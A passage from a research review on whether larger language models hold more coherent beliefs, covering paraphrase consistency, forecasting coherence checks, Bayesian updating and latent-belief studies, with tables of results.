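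On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% to 4.1% as the models grew, but W hardly changed. This improvement is about what the larger models' higher accuracy would predict. Users still benefit from seeing fewer contradictions, but the larger models' remaining mistakes depend on wording about as much as the smaller models' mistakes do. If the larger models had more determinate beliefs, one would expect their mistakes to depend on wording less.

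W falls with model size on the two factual tests up to 8 billion parameters, which partly supports the emergence hypothesis. On both tests, it then stays roughly level from 8 to 32 billion. That range covers only two doublings in one model family, so it can't show whether W would fall again in much larger models. GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published, has a W of about 0.23 on SimpleQA and 0.24 on TruthfulQA.

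### Flawed paraphrases and coarse labels

Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the tests themselves, because a good model should change its answer if a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning of a question. Human judgements matched the automatic checks least often on GSM8K (92.4%), where a paraphrase can easily lose a number or a condition. All 13 models did worse on the GSM8K paraphrases than on the original wordings, by 3 to 6 percentage points. The drop was similar in weak and strong models, as one would expect if a small share of the paraphrases no longer had the original answer.

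Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test after also requiring GPT-5 to confirm that each paraphrase had the same meaning.

| Model | Mismatch with original checks | Mismatch with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

They conclude that the overall pattern holds under stricter checks, since small changes in accuracy still hide larger mismatch rates. But while the stricter checks made no difference for the smallest model, they removed over a quarter of the mismatches for the largest Qwen3 and about half for GPT-4.1-mini. Flawed paraphrases account for a larger share of the mismatches when a model makes few mistakes of its own, so the flat values of W on GSM8K may conceal a real improvement with scale.

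Labeling answers only as correct or incorrect distorts the comparison in the same direction. If a model answers 12 to one paraphrase of a word problem and 15 to another, and the right answer is 14, both answers are labeled incorrect and therefore count as consistent. Faghih and colleagues also compared the numbers themselves. For the smallest Qwen3, the chance that the answers to two paraphrases disagreed rose from 0.23 when they compared labels to 0.42 when they compared numbers. For the largest, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.11. Labels miss much more inconsistency in small models because small models give more wrong answers.

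No such comparison exists for the factual tests, which still count a model as consistent if it answers London to one wording and Glasgow to another. The overlapping answers in Hagström and colleagues' test instead make models look less consistent than they are.

### Whether the model knew the answer all along

When a model answers some wordings of a question correctly and others incorrectly, Faghih and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it has the knowledge but sometimes fails to retrieve it. On TruthfulQA, the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, correctly answered 65% of the original questions, 76% in at least one wording and 44% in every wording. The smallest model's figures were 20%, 43% and 9%. The gap between the last two figures is about as wide in the largest model (31 percentage points) as in the smallest (35).

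Scale looks more beneficial when measured by the share of right answers that stay right under every rewording. This share rises from 42% in the smallest model to 68% in the largest, or 85% when the largest uses reasoning. GPT-4.1 scores 77% without reasoning. Greater accuracy could again explain some of this rise.

One right answer is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Faghih and colleagues suggest. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers, but a model seldom chooses among thousands, since loose associations with Scotland may narrow the options to a few cities. If a model with no settled belief says "Edinburgh" 30% of the time, independently for each wording, it will say it at least once in five wordings 83% of the time.

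In a follow-up experiment, Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six gave more correct answers, which the researchers interpret as a partial recovery of hidden knowledge. But writing paraphrases seems mainly to have made the weaker models more willing to guess. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters also guessed much more often and was no more accurate when it did. GPT-4.1's accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%.

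### Changes in format

A prompt can also change in ways unrelated to the question, such as the capital letters or punctuation around the answer options. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied such changes in 50 open models. They measured how words in the question combine to support the right answer, rather than just comparing answers.

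They hide different sets of words and record the log-odds of the right answer each time. Suppose the log-odds are 0 when both "lay" and "eggs" are hidden, 0.2 with only "lay" visible, 0.3 with only "eggs" visible and 1.1 with both visible. The interaction between the two words is 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0, or 0.6, which is how much their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The same calculation extends to larger groups of words.

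One question asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt switched a model's choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed (from 0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" dropped from 0.52 to −0.06.

Within each series of models, interactions among words became more stable as model size increased. The same was true for paraphrased prompts in open-ended tasks. This is good evidence that scale reduces sensitivity to wording, and it covers more models than any of the studies above. However, the gains came mainly from interactions among a few words, while those among many words stayed unstable. The most stable model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, still scored 1.27 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (every important interaction reverses its sign).

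In the examples Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60 to 80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size even when the model's answer stayed the same. Two matching answers may therefore come from quite different processing. But hiding words produces broken sentences, and a model's response to those may not reveal much about how it handles a normal question.

Among models that take images as well as text, larger ones don't always answer more consistently. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about images in 48 formats, which differed only in how they labelled and separated the options. On one benchmark, accuracy varied across formats by 9.1 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and by 2.7 for the 32-billion one.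 In Gemma 3, the range instead grew with size, from 3.9 points at 4 billion parameters to 5.9 at 27 billion. It was 4.2 points for both the nano version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the more accurate mini version.

Tokenization causes some of this instability. A model's tokenizer may split "(A)" into the tokens "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model has to output, never appears in its input. Accuracy often fell in models whose tokenizers did this. Rosenthal and colleagues found a weakness in the models and the tests, but failing to output the right letter is not evidence of an unstable belief about the image.

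### Disagreement in frontier models

Some of the most capable models still give conflicting answers when a question is changed much more than this. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, from Mistral 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 1,433 questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question directly, and then again with the question split into steps. For the capital question, the steps were to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost.

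Agreement between the direct and the step-by-step answers rose with model size, but even among the most accurate models it reached only 59.7% on MuSiQue, the benchmark where the frontier models did worst. Agreement is harder to achieve here than between answers to paraphrased questions, because a mistake at any step can change the final answer. The low figure is also partly due to low accuracy, since GPT-5.1, the most accurate model on MuSiQue, got only 54% of the questions right when answering directly. Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was as high as 0.98.

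Madhwal and colleagues also report the ratio of correct direct answers that the step-by-step method confirmed to those it contradicted. In models with about 8 billion parameters, the ratio was often near 1 or lower, so the method confirmed about half of the correct answers or fewer. Models with 30 to 70 billion parameters typically had ratios between 2 and 10 (67 to 91% confirmed), and the highest ratios for Gemini 2.5 Pro were above 50 (more than 98% confirmed).

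Like the division used for LLaMA, this ratio counts only right answers, and here the gain with scale is much larger. In the frontier models, disagreement between the two methods was a strong sign that the direct answer was wrong. That fits a gap in the model's knowledge better than a firm false belief, which would tend to produce the same mistake with both methods.

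## Logical and probabilistic coherence between related claims

Two claims can differ in meaning and still constrain each other's probabilities. Edinburgh is in Scotland, so to be coherent, a model that gives a probability of 0.7 to "Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh" must give at least 0.7 to "Anne Redpath died in Scotland". If it gives 0.7 to every paraphrase of the first claim and 0.6 to every paraphrase of the second, it is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but its credences are incoherent. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must also add up to 1, and a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. There are also rules for how a credence should change given new evidence.

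A model could pass a paraphrase test by recognising that two sentences are alike, whereas coherence depends on how their contents are related. Coherent claims can still be false. For example, a model that places Redpath's death in London, and therefore in England, is coherent even if Redpath died elsewhere.

Accuracy complicates these tests too, because a model that knows every answer for certain can't contradict itself. Researchers therefore often test coherence on forecasts, where nobody knows the answers yet.

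### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events such as whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. Besides paraphrases and negations, they checked quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. A fourth check used Bayes' rule:

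P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

Here P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen, so they must match. The table shows how often each model's violation score, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Cases | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
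| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues report a clear improvement on every check except Bayes' rule, and suggest that more complex checks could keep exposing failures even in much better models. The Bayesian result gives limited support for this, because one model failed 35 times and the other 30, which is too few to distinguish no improvement from a fairly large one.

The Bayesian check is also stricter, because its score is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B, 0.5 to A given B, and 0.5 to B given A. Then P(A|B)P(B) is 0.20 and P(B|A)P(A) is 0.25. The square root of the gap is 0.22, which counts as a strong violation. On the negation check, the same error of 0.1 in one probability would score only 0.1.

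Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It sometimes assigned very different winning chances to equivalent positions, such as a board and its mirror image. Searching eight times as many nodes cut the number of these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The decline roughly followed a power law, with each halving of failures requiring about two to four times as much search. A chess engine isn't a language model, but this result shows that incoherence can shrink steadily with more computation and still occur in a system of superhuman ability.

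### Ten checks and a betting measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and scored all of them in one unit, the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. If p is 0.89 and q is 0.01, p + q differs from 1 by the same 0.1, but the profit is about 0.06. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1 because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more to a bettor than the difference between 50% and 60%.

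The next table shows how often three OpenAI models exceeded the threshold. The first two models predicted events taken from news articles, while GPT-4o predicted events up to 2028, so its figures are not directly comparable with theirs.

| Check | Requirement | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 43% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | Equal probabilities for equivalent claims | 27% | 53% | 37% |
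| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 13% | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 38% | 57% | 46% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 27% | 45% | 35% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 75% | 63% | 58% |
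| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 88% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 85% | 54% | 65% |

o1-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and Paleka and colleagues call it one of the best of its time. Yet it violated seven of the ten checks more often than GPT-4o-mini, which had to reply with a bare number.

o1-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini on the last three checks, which are exactly the ones that a forecaster who answered 0.5 to everything would fail. The conditional check, for example, would require this forecaster to give the conjunction a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it would answer 0.5. It would pass the other seven checks without knowing anything. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than such a forecaster, but cautious answers may still explain part of its advantage on the easier checks. o1-mini's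 lead on the three harder checks is also uncertain. It violated them less often, but the guaranteed profit from betting against it was lower on only one of them, the double conditional.

The study also included Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), which is lower for better forecasters. They left out models that scored worse than they would have by always answering 0.5, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama when it answered without reasoning. Among the rest, violations on the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 for questions from prediction sites and 0.71 for news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. More accurate forecasters were more coherent mainly on the checks that a model would fail by always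 answering 0.5.

### Repairing one rule at a time

If a model's answers all came from one set of credences, making it more coherent on one rule might also make it more coherent on others. Paleka and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini for the probabilities of a claim and its negation, replacing both with the nearest coherent pair, and repeating these steps.

After four rounds, negation violations fell from 43% to 9%, but violations of the "and" rule rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairing the expected-evidence rule worked better. It nearly halved the average violation over all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy. Still, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain on rules they had not repaired.

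Prompting gave a similar result in Fluri and colleagues' study. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Larger models might pass common checks because they learned a similar trick for each one in training. Passing checks that developers are unlikely to have trained on is therefore better evidence that a model has a shared set of credences.

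### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

The most direct evidence that larger models are more coherent comes from Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. They examined how evidence in a prompt changes the probabilities that base models assign to text. For two rival hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compute

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

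observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

By Bayes' theorem, the two should be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them across many hypotheses and pieces of evidence.

One of their examples concerns a speaker whose favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

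| Quantity | Austen | Shakespeare | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the name before the evidence | 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.69 |
| Probability of the evidence after the name | 0.000004 | 0.000001 | 1.39 |
| Probability of the name after the evidence | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |

The expected update is 1.39 and the observed update is 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69, so the model moved in the right direction but only half as far as it should have. The evidence should have made Austen twice as probable as Shakespeare, but it only made them equally probable.

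Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write hypotheses and evidence in ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model. In tests of five model families with up to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between BCC and the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. The table compares two models from each family, with the smaller model's figure before the slash and the larger model's after. The gradient is the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1, and the last column shows how often observed and expected updates have the same sign.

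| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.477 / 0.595 | 0.351 / 0.329 | 64.4% / 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.00 | 0.505 / 0.681 | 0.340 / 0.396 | 63.7% / 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.31 | 0.594 / 0.688 | 0.295 / 0.352 | 70.4% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.658 / 0.739 | 0.381 / 0.457 | 73.8% / 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.77 | 0.667 / 0.743 | 0.390 / 0.482 | 74.3% / 75.8% |

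The larger models here also tend to be newer, so the figures within families are more convincing than the overall correlation. Between the two models in each row, BCC rises by 0.030 to 0.036 per doubling of parameters. This holds in all five families, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, which were released several years apart. It is the most regular relationship between size and any form of consistency in the studies covered so far.

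BCC also rose as the Pythia models were trained on more text, but the increase was not statistically significant. BCC was significantly correlated with four of six capability benchmarks.

### What a high correlation can hide

If the model in the Austen example made updates half as large as they should be for every pair of authors, its BCC would still be a perfect 1. Correlation ignores the size of the updates, so we also need the gradient. Every model that Imran and colleagues tested had a gradient below 1, and the highest in the table was 0.482.

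The gradient rises with size in four of the five families, but this isn't independent of the rise in BCC. An ordinary regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so it rises with the correlation if that ratio stays the same. Dividing each gradient by its BCC gives the size of the observed updates relative to the expected ones. As models get larger, this ratio barely changes in Falcon 3 (0.50 to 0.51), rises modestly in Llama 3 (0.58 to 0.62) and Qwen 2.5 (0.58 to 0.65), and falls in Pythia and GPT-2. Larger models' updates therefore correlate more strongly with those expected from Bayes' theorem, but they don't generally get closer to the right size.

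Noise may account for part of the shortfall. An evidence sentence contains many tokens, and each can shift the sentence's probability for reasons unrelated to the hypotheses, such as rhythm or word choice. If noise and real evidence contribute equally to the variance of the expected updates, even a perfectly Bayesian model would have a gradient of 0.5. Consistent with this, Imran and colleagues found lower gradients for evidence to which the models assigned lower probabilities.

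A perfect predictor of human writing could violate Bayes' theorem on this test. The expected update comes from text in which the author's name precedes the preference, while the observed update comes from text in which the name follows it, and people may not write the two orders equally often for every author. A low gradient therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks coherent beliefs. A high BCC doesn't prove that it has them either, because the test concerns an imaginary speaker's taste in books, and there is no fact about that for the model to know.

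### Errors or correlations

Imran and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the flat Bayesian result for GPT-4, and they suggest that the difference in metrics explains this. Fluri and colleagues measured the size of errors, which favors models with vague predictions. A model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score, because its expected and observed updates would both be 0.

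Milder differences in confidence can also distort the error measure. Suppose a small model's expected updates are all 0.5 or −0.5 and its actual updates are half as large, while a large model's expected updates are all 4 or −4 and its actual updates are three-quarters as large. The large model is proportionally closer to Bayes' theorem, but its average squared error is 1, against 0.0625 for the small one. Imran and colleagues saw this kind of distortion when they changed the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities flatter or sharper. The error measure was much more sensitive to temperature than BCC was.

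This is a good reason to distrust raw errors, but it doesn't explain the GPT-4 result well. Fluri and colleagues' negation and paraphrase checks also measure errors, and a model could pass them by answering 0.5 to everything, yet GPT-4 improved a great deal on them. The small number of Bayesian cases and the strict threshold are simpler explanations. The studies also tested different things, since one used probabilities that chat models wrote after reasoning and the other used base models' token probabilities.

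The choice of metric may also affect the main result. A project page for *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* presents an error measure as the study's main metric and describes the finding as contrary to expectations. Researchers could avoid doubt about which metric they chose and why by deciding, before seeing the data, to report a correlation, a gradient and an error.

### The reversal curse

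A model that has learned "A is B" in training may fail to infer "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Scale may not remove this incoherence, because extra parameters don't obviously help a model infer the reverse of a fact that its training text states in only one order.

Imran and colleagues consider the reversal curse as an explanation for GPT-4's flat Bayesian result, since P(A | B) and P(B | A) run in opposite directions. They doubt it, because larger models do better on their own test, which also uses both directions. The curse also fits forecasts poorly, because they concern future events that no training text could have reported in either order.

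The argument from BCC rules out only a strong form of the curse, in which the reverse inference fails completely. Critics probably write "Austen was a keen social observer" more often than they put the description before the name. A model trained on such text might learn a strong link from name to description and a weaker one back. Its expected updates would then be larger than its observed ones, producing low gradients, while BCC could still rise with model size. Noise would produce the same pattern, so the gradients can't show whether a weak form of the curse is present.

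The reversal curse concerns facts learned in training, so tests that put the facts in the prompt can't show whether larger models overcome it. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same new facts stated in one order, then questioning them in the other order.

### Coherence inside and outside a conversation

Newer studies disagree on how Bayesian language models are, partly because their tasks differ. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of biased coin flips and found that their predictions broadly followed Bayes' theorem. The main errors came from poor starting assumptions about the coin. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without reasoning fail to update accurately, whatever their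 family or release year, even on a simple task in which an exact formula gives the right answer. If newer models are generally more capable, their failure is evidence that capability alone doesn't produce coherent updating.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* also finds that stronger models are mostly coherent when they give all their probabilities in one dialogue, but often incoherent when they give them in separate conversations. Within one dialogue, a model that has just written 0.7 for Edinburgh can use that number to choose a compatible one for Scotland, even if it held neither credence beforehand. Coherence across conversations is therefore better evidence of a stored belief.

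Two models tested in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) combined evidence almost optimally in a scenario about doctors, nurses and gender. But their final probabilities changed substantially with the order in which the researchers asked for the estimates, and this effect was larger in the models than in people.

A related test checks whether a model's predictions stay the same on average when it continues from its own guesses. Suppose a model gives a 0.6 chance of heads on the next flip. If it would move to 0.7 after seeing heads and 0.45 after seeing tails, its average next prediction is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45, which is again 0.6. If it would stay at 0.6 after tails, the average becomes 0.66, although it has learned nothing new. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's average next prediction must equal its current one, which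 is called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments by Falck and colleagues in 2024 in which language models violated this property on simple synthetic data.

### Two sets of probabilities from one model

All these tests need a way to extract a probability, and the method can matter as much as the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items with three possible labels each. They asked the model whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. In one version they read the probability that the model's next token would be "yes", and in the other the model wrote its probability as a number. They compared both methods with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

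The probabilities a model gives a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.122 for Qwen's written probabilities and 0.293 for its token probabilities. Judging by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and it was no more coherent when it was more confident. Jev was incoherent too, with violations about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels, only one of which can apply, summed to 1.14.

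The study tested only one size of Qwen, without reasoning, so it can't show a trend with scale. Stronger models may do much better on this rule. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

Qwen's two sets of results are a problem for any claim about its beliefs, because one method makes the model look more than twice as incoherent as the other, even with identical weights and questions. Written probabilities come closer to obeying the rules, but a model could learn to write coherent numbers that don't affect anything else it does. To look for a reason to prefer one set, researchers can test which better explains the model's decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well written probabilities explain decisions in medical diagnosis.

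## Whether one underlying belief predicts many different answers

If a model has a credence of 0.4 that a patient has kidney disease, that credence should affect the probability it writes down, how it describes the likelihood in words, whether it recommends a test, and which bets on the diagnosis it accepts. An observer could then work out the credence from some of these answers and predict the others. If each answer came from a separate habit, seeing some of them would help much less in predicting the rest.

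Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a latent variable, a number that nobody observes directly and that each answer reflects with some noise. They tested highly capable and weaker models this way.

### From one number to sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and judges whether one player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

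The model answered 16 prompts about each case. One prompt asked for a probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a choice between two options, such as whether to screen the patient.

The statistical model assigns each case a single number z between 0 and 1, the latent belief. For decision j, it assumes that

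log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ > 0

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). If α is 1.39 and β is 2, for example, the model says "yes" 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% of the time when z is 1/3 and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. The decision threshold is 1/3, the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" more abrupt.

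Because β must be positive, "yes" can only become more likely as z rises. Without a restriction like this monotonicity condition, the claim that one number predicts every answer would be almost trivially true, since a number with enough digits can encode any list of answers. For example, 0.1011 could stand for "yes, no, yes, yes".

Smolin and Wilder also assume that the probabilities a model writes equal z on average, which puts z on the probability scale. They estimated each α and β on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

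### Three framings of one decision

Twelve of the decisions come in matched groups of three. The table shows one group for kidney disease and the right answer for an agent that cares only about the expected result.

| Framing | Instruction | Credence of 0.4 | Credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | Screen | Don't screen |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | Accept (0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2) | Decline (0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1) |
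| Costs | A missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm | Screen (expected cost 0.6, against 0.8 for not screening) | Don't screen (0.6, against 0.7 for screening) |

A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking if rz > 1 − z, or equivalently if z > 1/(r + 1). The same threshold applies if a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

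Twelve yes-or-no answers can form 4,096 patterns, but a perfectly coherent agent could produce only five of them. An agent with a credence of 0.15 would say "yes" to the six prompts with thresholds of 5% and 10% and "no" to the other six. The statistical model is less strict, because it allows random variation and estimates a separate threshold for each prompt.

### How well the inferred belief predicts answers

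Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values and uses the same scale. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the inferred belief explained 60 to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower. Adding a second latent number, or allowing more complicated relationships between the inferred belief and the answers, made almost no difference to the predictions.

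In these tests, Smolin and Wilder had already seen how the model responded to each prompt on other cases. In a harder version, they replaced the separate thresholds with the threshold that each instruction implies. They then estimated the remaining parameters from two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They also trained on two domains and predicted decisions in the third, then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, AUROC remained close to 1. For weaker models, predictions were significantly less accurate than when they had seen examples of the same kind.

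This is the strongest evidence in the study for a shared belief. An observer could fit a separate habit to each kind of question, but would then have no reason to expect the answers about bets to match those about screening costs.

The estimated thresholds also show framing effects, where a model answers equivalent decisions differently depending on how they are framed. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to act on the same odds in another framing. A person who dislikes risk might do the same, so this need not be an error. GPT-5.6 Terra largely lacked these effects, and its thresholds were close to the instructed ones. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, since their answers vary together across framings, but may not hold them as probabilities.

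Asking a capable model for a single probability worked nearly as well as combining many answers. For the best models, one written probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured by how far concordance exceeded 0.5. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the written probability alone would give more than 0.86.

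### Other explanations for the trend

Smolin and Wilder order their models by capability, so their trend is only indirect evidence about size. Three of the nine models are Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the other six come from five other developers. The trend supports a claim about capable models, whatever made them capable, though a defender of the emergence hypothesis can reply that size is one way to gain capability.

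Accuracy is another possible explanation, as it was for paraphrases. Suppose that a model's written probabilities and its decisions each correlate with the patients' real risk but are otherwise unrelated. If both correlations are 0.6, the two kinds of answer correlate with each other at 0.36. If both are 0.9, they correlate at 0.81. A more capable model could therefore seem to have one underlying belief about each patient because it judged the patient's risk accurately each time it answered.

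One of Smolin and Wilder's checks does little to rule this out. They found that in highly capable models, once an observer knows the inferred belief, a decision gives little further information about whether the patient is really ill. But they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision itself, so the decision would add little in any case. A better check would look at cases where the inferred belief is badly wrong. If a model has one belief, its decisions should reflect the same mistake.

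Missing answers are less of a problem. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could parse all 16 answers, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about 3% per answer would explain this loss. Dropping cases that confuse a model probably makes its remaining answers look more coherent. Since weaker models lost more cases, the real gap between weak and strong models may be wider than reported.

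All the tasks are single decisions about an unknown with two possible values, so the results may not extend to long conversations or to choices that depend on each other. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge this and defend the restriction by noting that decision theory makes exact predictions for such tasks. The transfer between medicine, games and social science is some evidence that the finding is not specific to one subject.

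A more serious worry is that strong models may just be good at following instructions. The prompts have the model reason before it answers, so it can write that the probability is about 0.4, note that this exceeds one third, and accept the bet. That would explain why its answers agree across framings once it has a number, but not why it arrives at a similar number each time, which requires some stable way of judging the case.

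Models also don't apply such rules automatically. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models decline questions and penalised wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 90%. The models' stated confidence was often useful, but they mostly failed to use it well when deciding whether to answer, and kept answering when penalties were high. This makes the agreement between framings in Smolin and Wilder's study more impressive. It is also evidence against a general link between belief and action, because the models had a usable estimate and mostly didn't act on it well.

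### When stated probabilities and decisions disagree

Yamin and colleagues tested a stricter claim, that a model's stated probability contains all the relevant information its decisions use. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses 40 of them with it, and those 40 have the disease more often than the other 60. Its decisions must then reflect information that the 30% figure leaves out.

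They gave the models 200 cases from each of four medical datasets and asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations. They then trained a program to predict the true condition, first from the written probability alone and then from the probability and the diagnosis together. The first column of figures shows how much adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error. The next shows how far the written probabilities moved when the prompt included a notice that a standard scoring rule would grade them, and the last shows how much the probabilities varied across repeats of the same prompt.

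| Model | Reduction in error from the decision | Change with scoring rule | Variation with same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.218 | 0.097 |

Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, had the largest gap on average and was the only one whose probabilities moved much more than usual when the prompt mentioned scoring. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5's gap. The gaps varied widely between datasets. For DeepSeek R1, the decision reduced the error by 22% on the heart disease dataset and slightly increased it on the crying infants dataset. A separate statistical test found some leftover information in the decisions for every model on every dataset.

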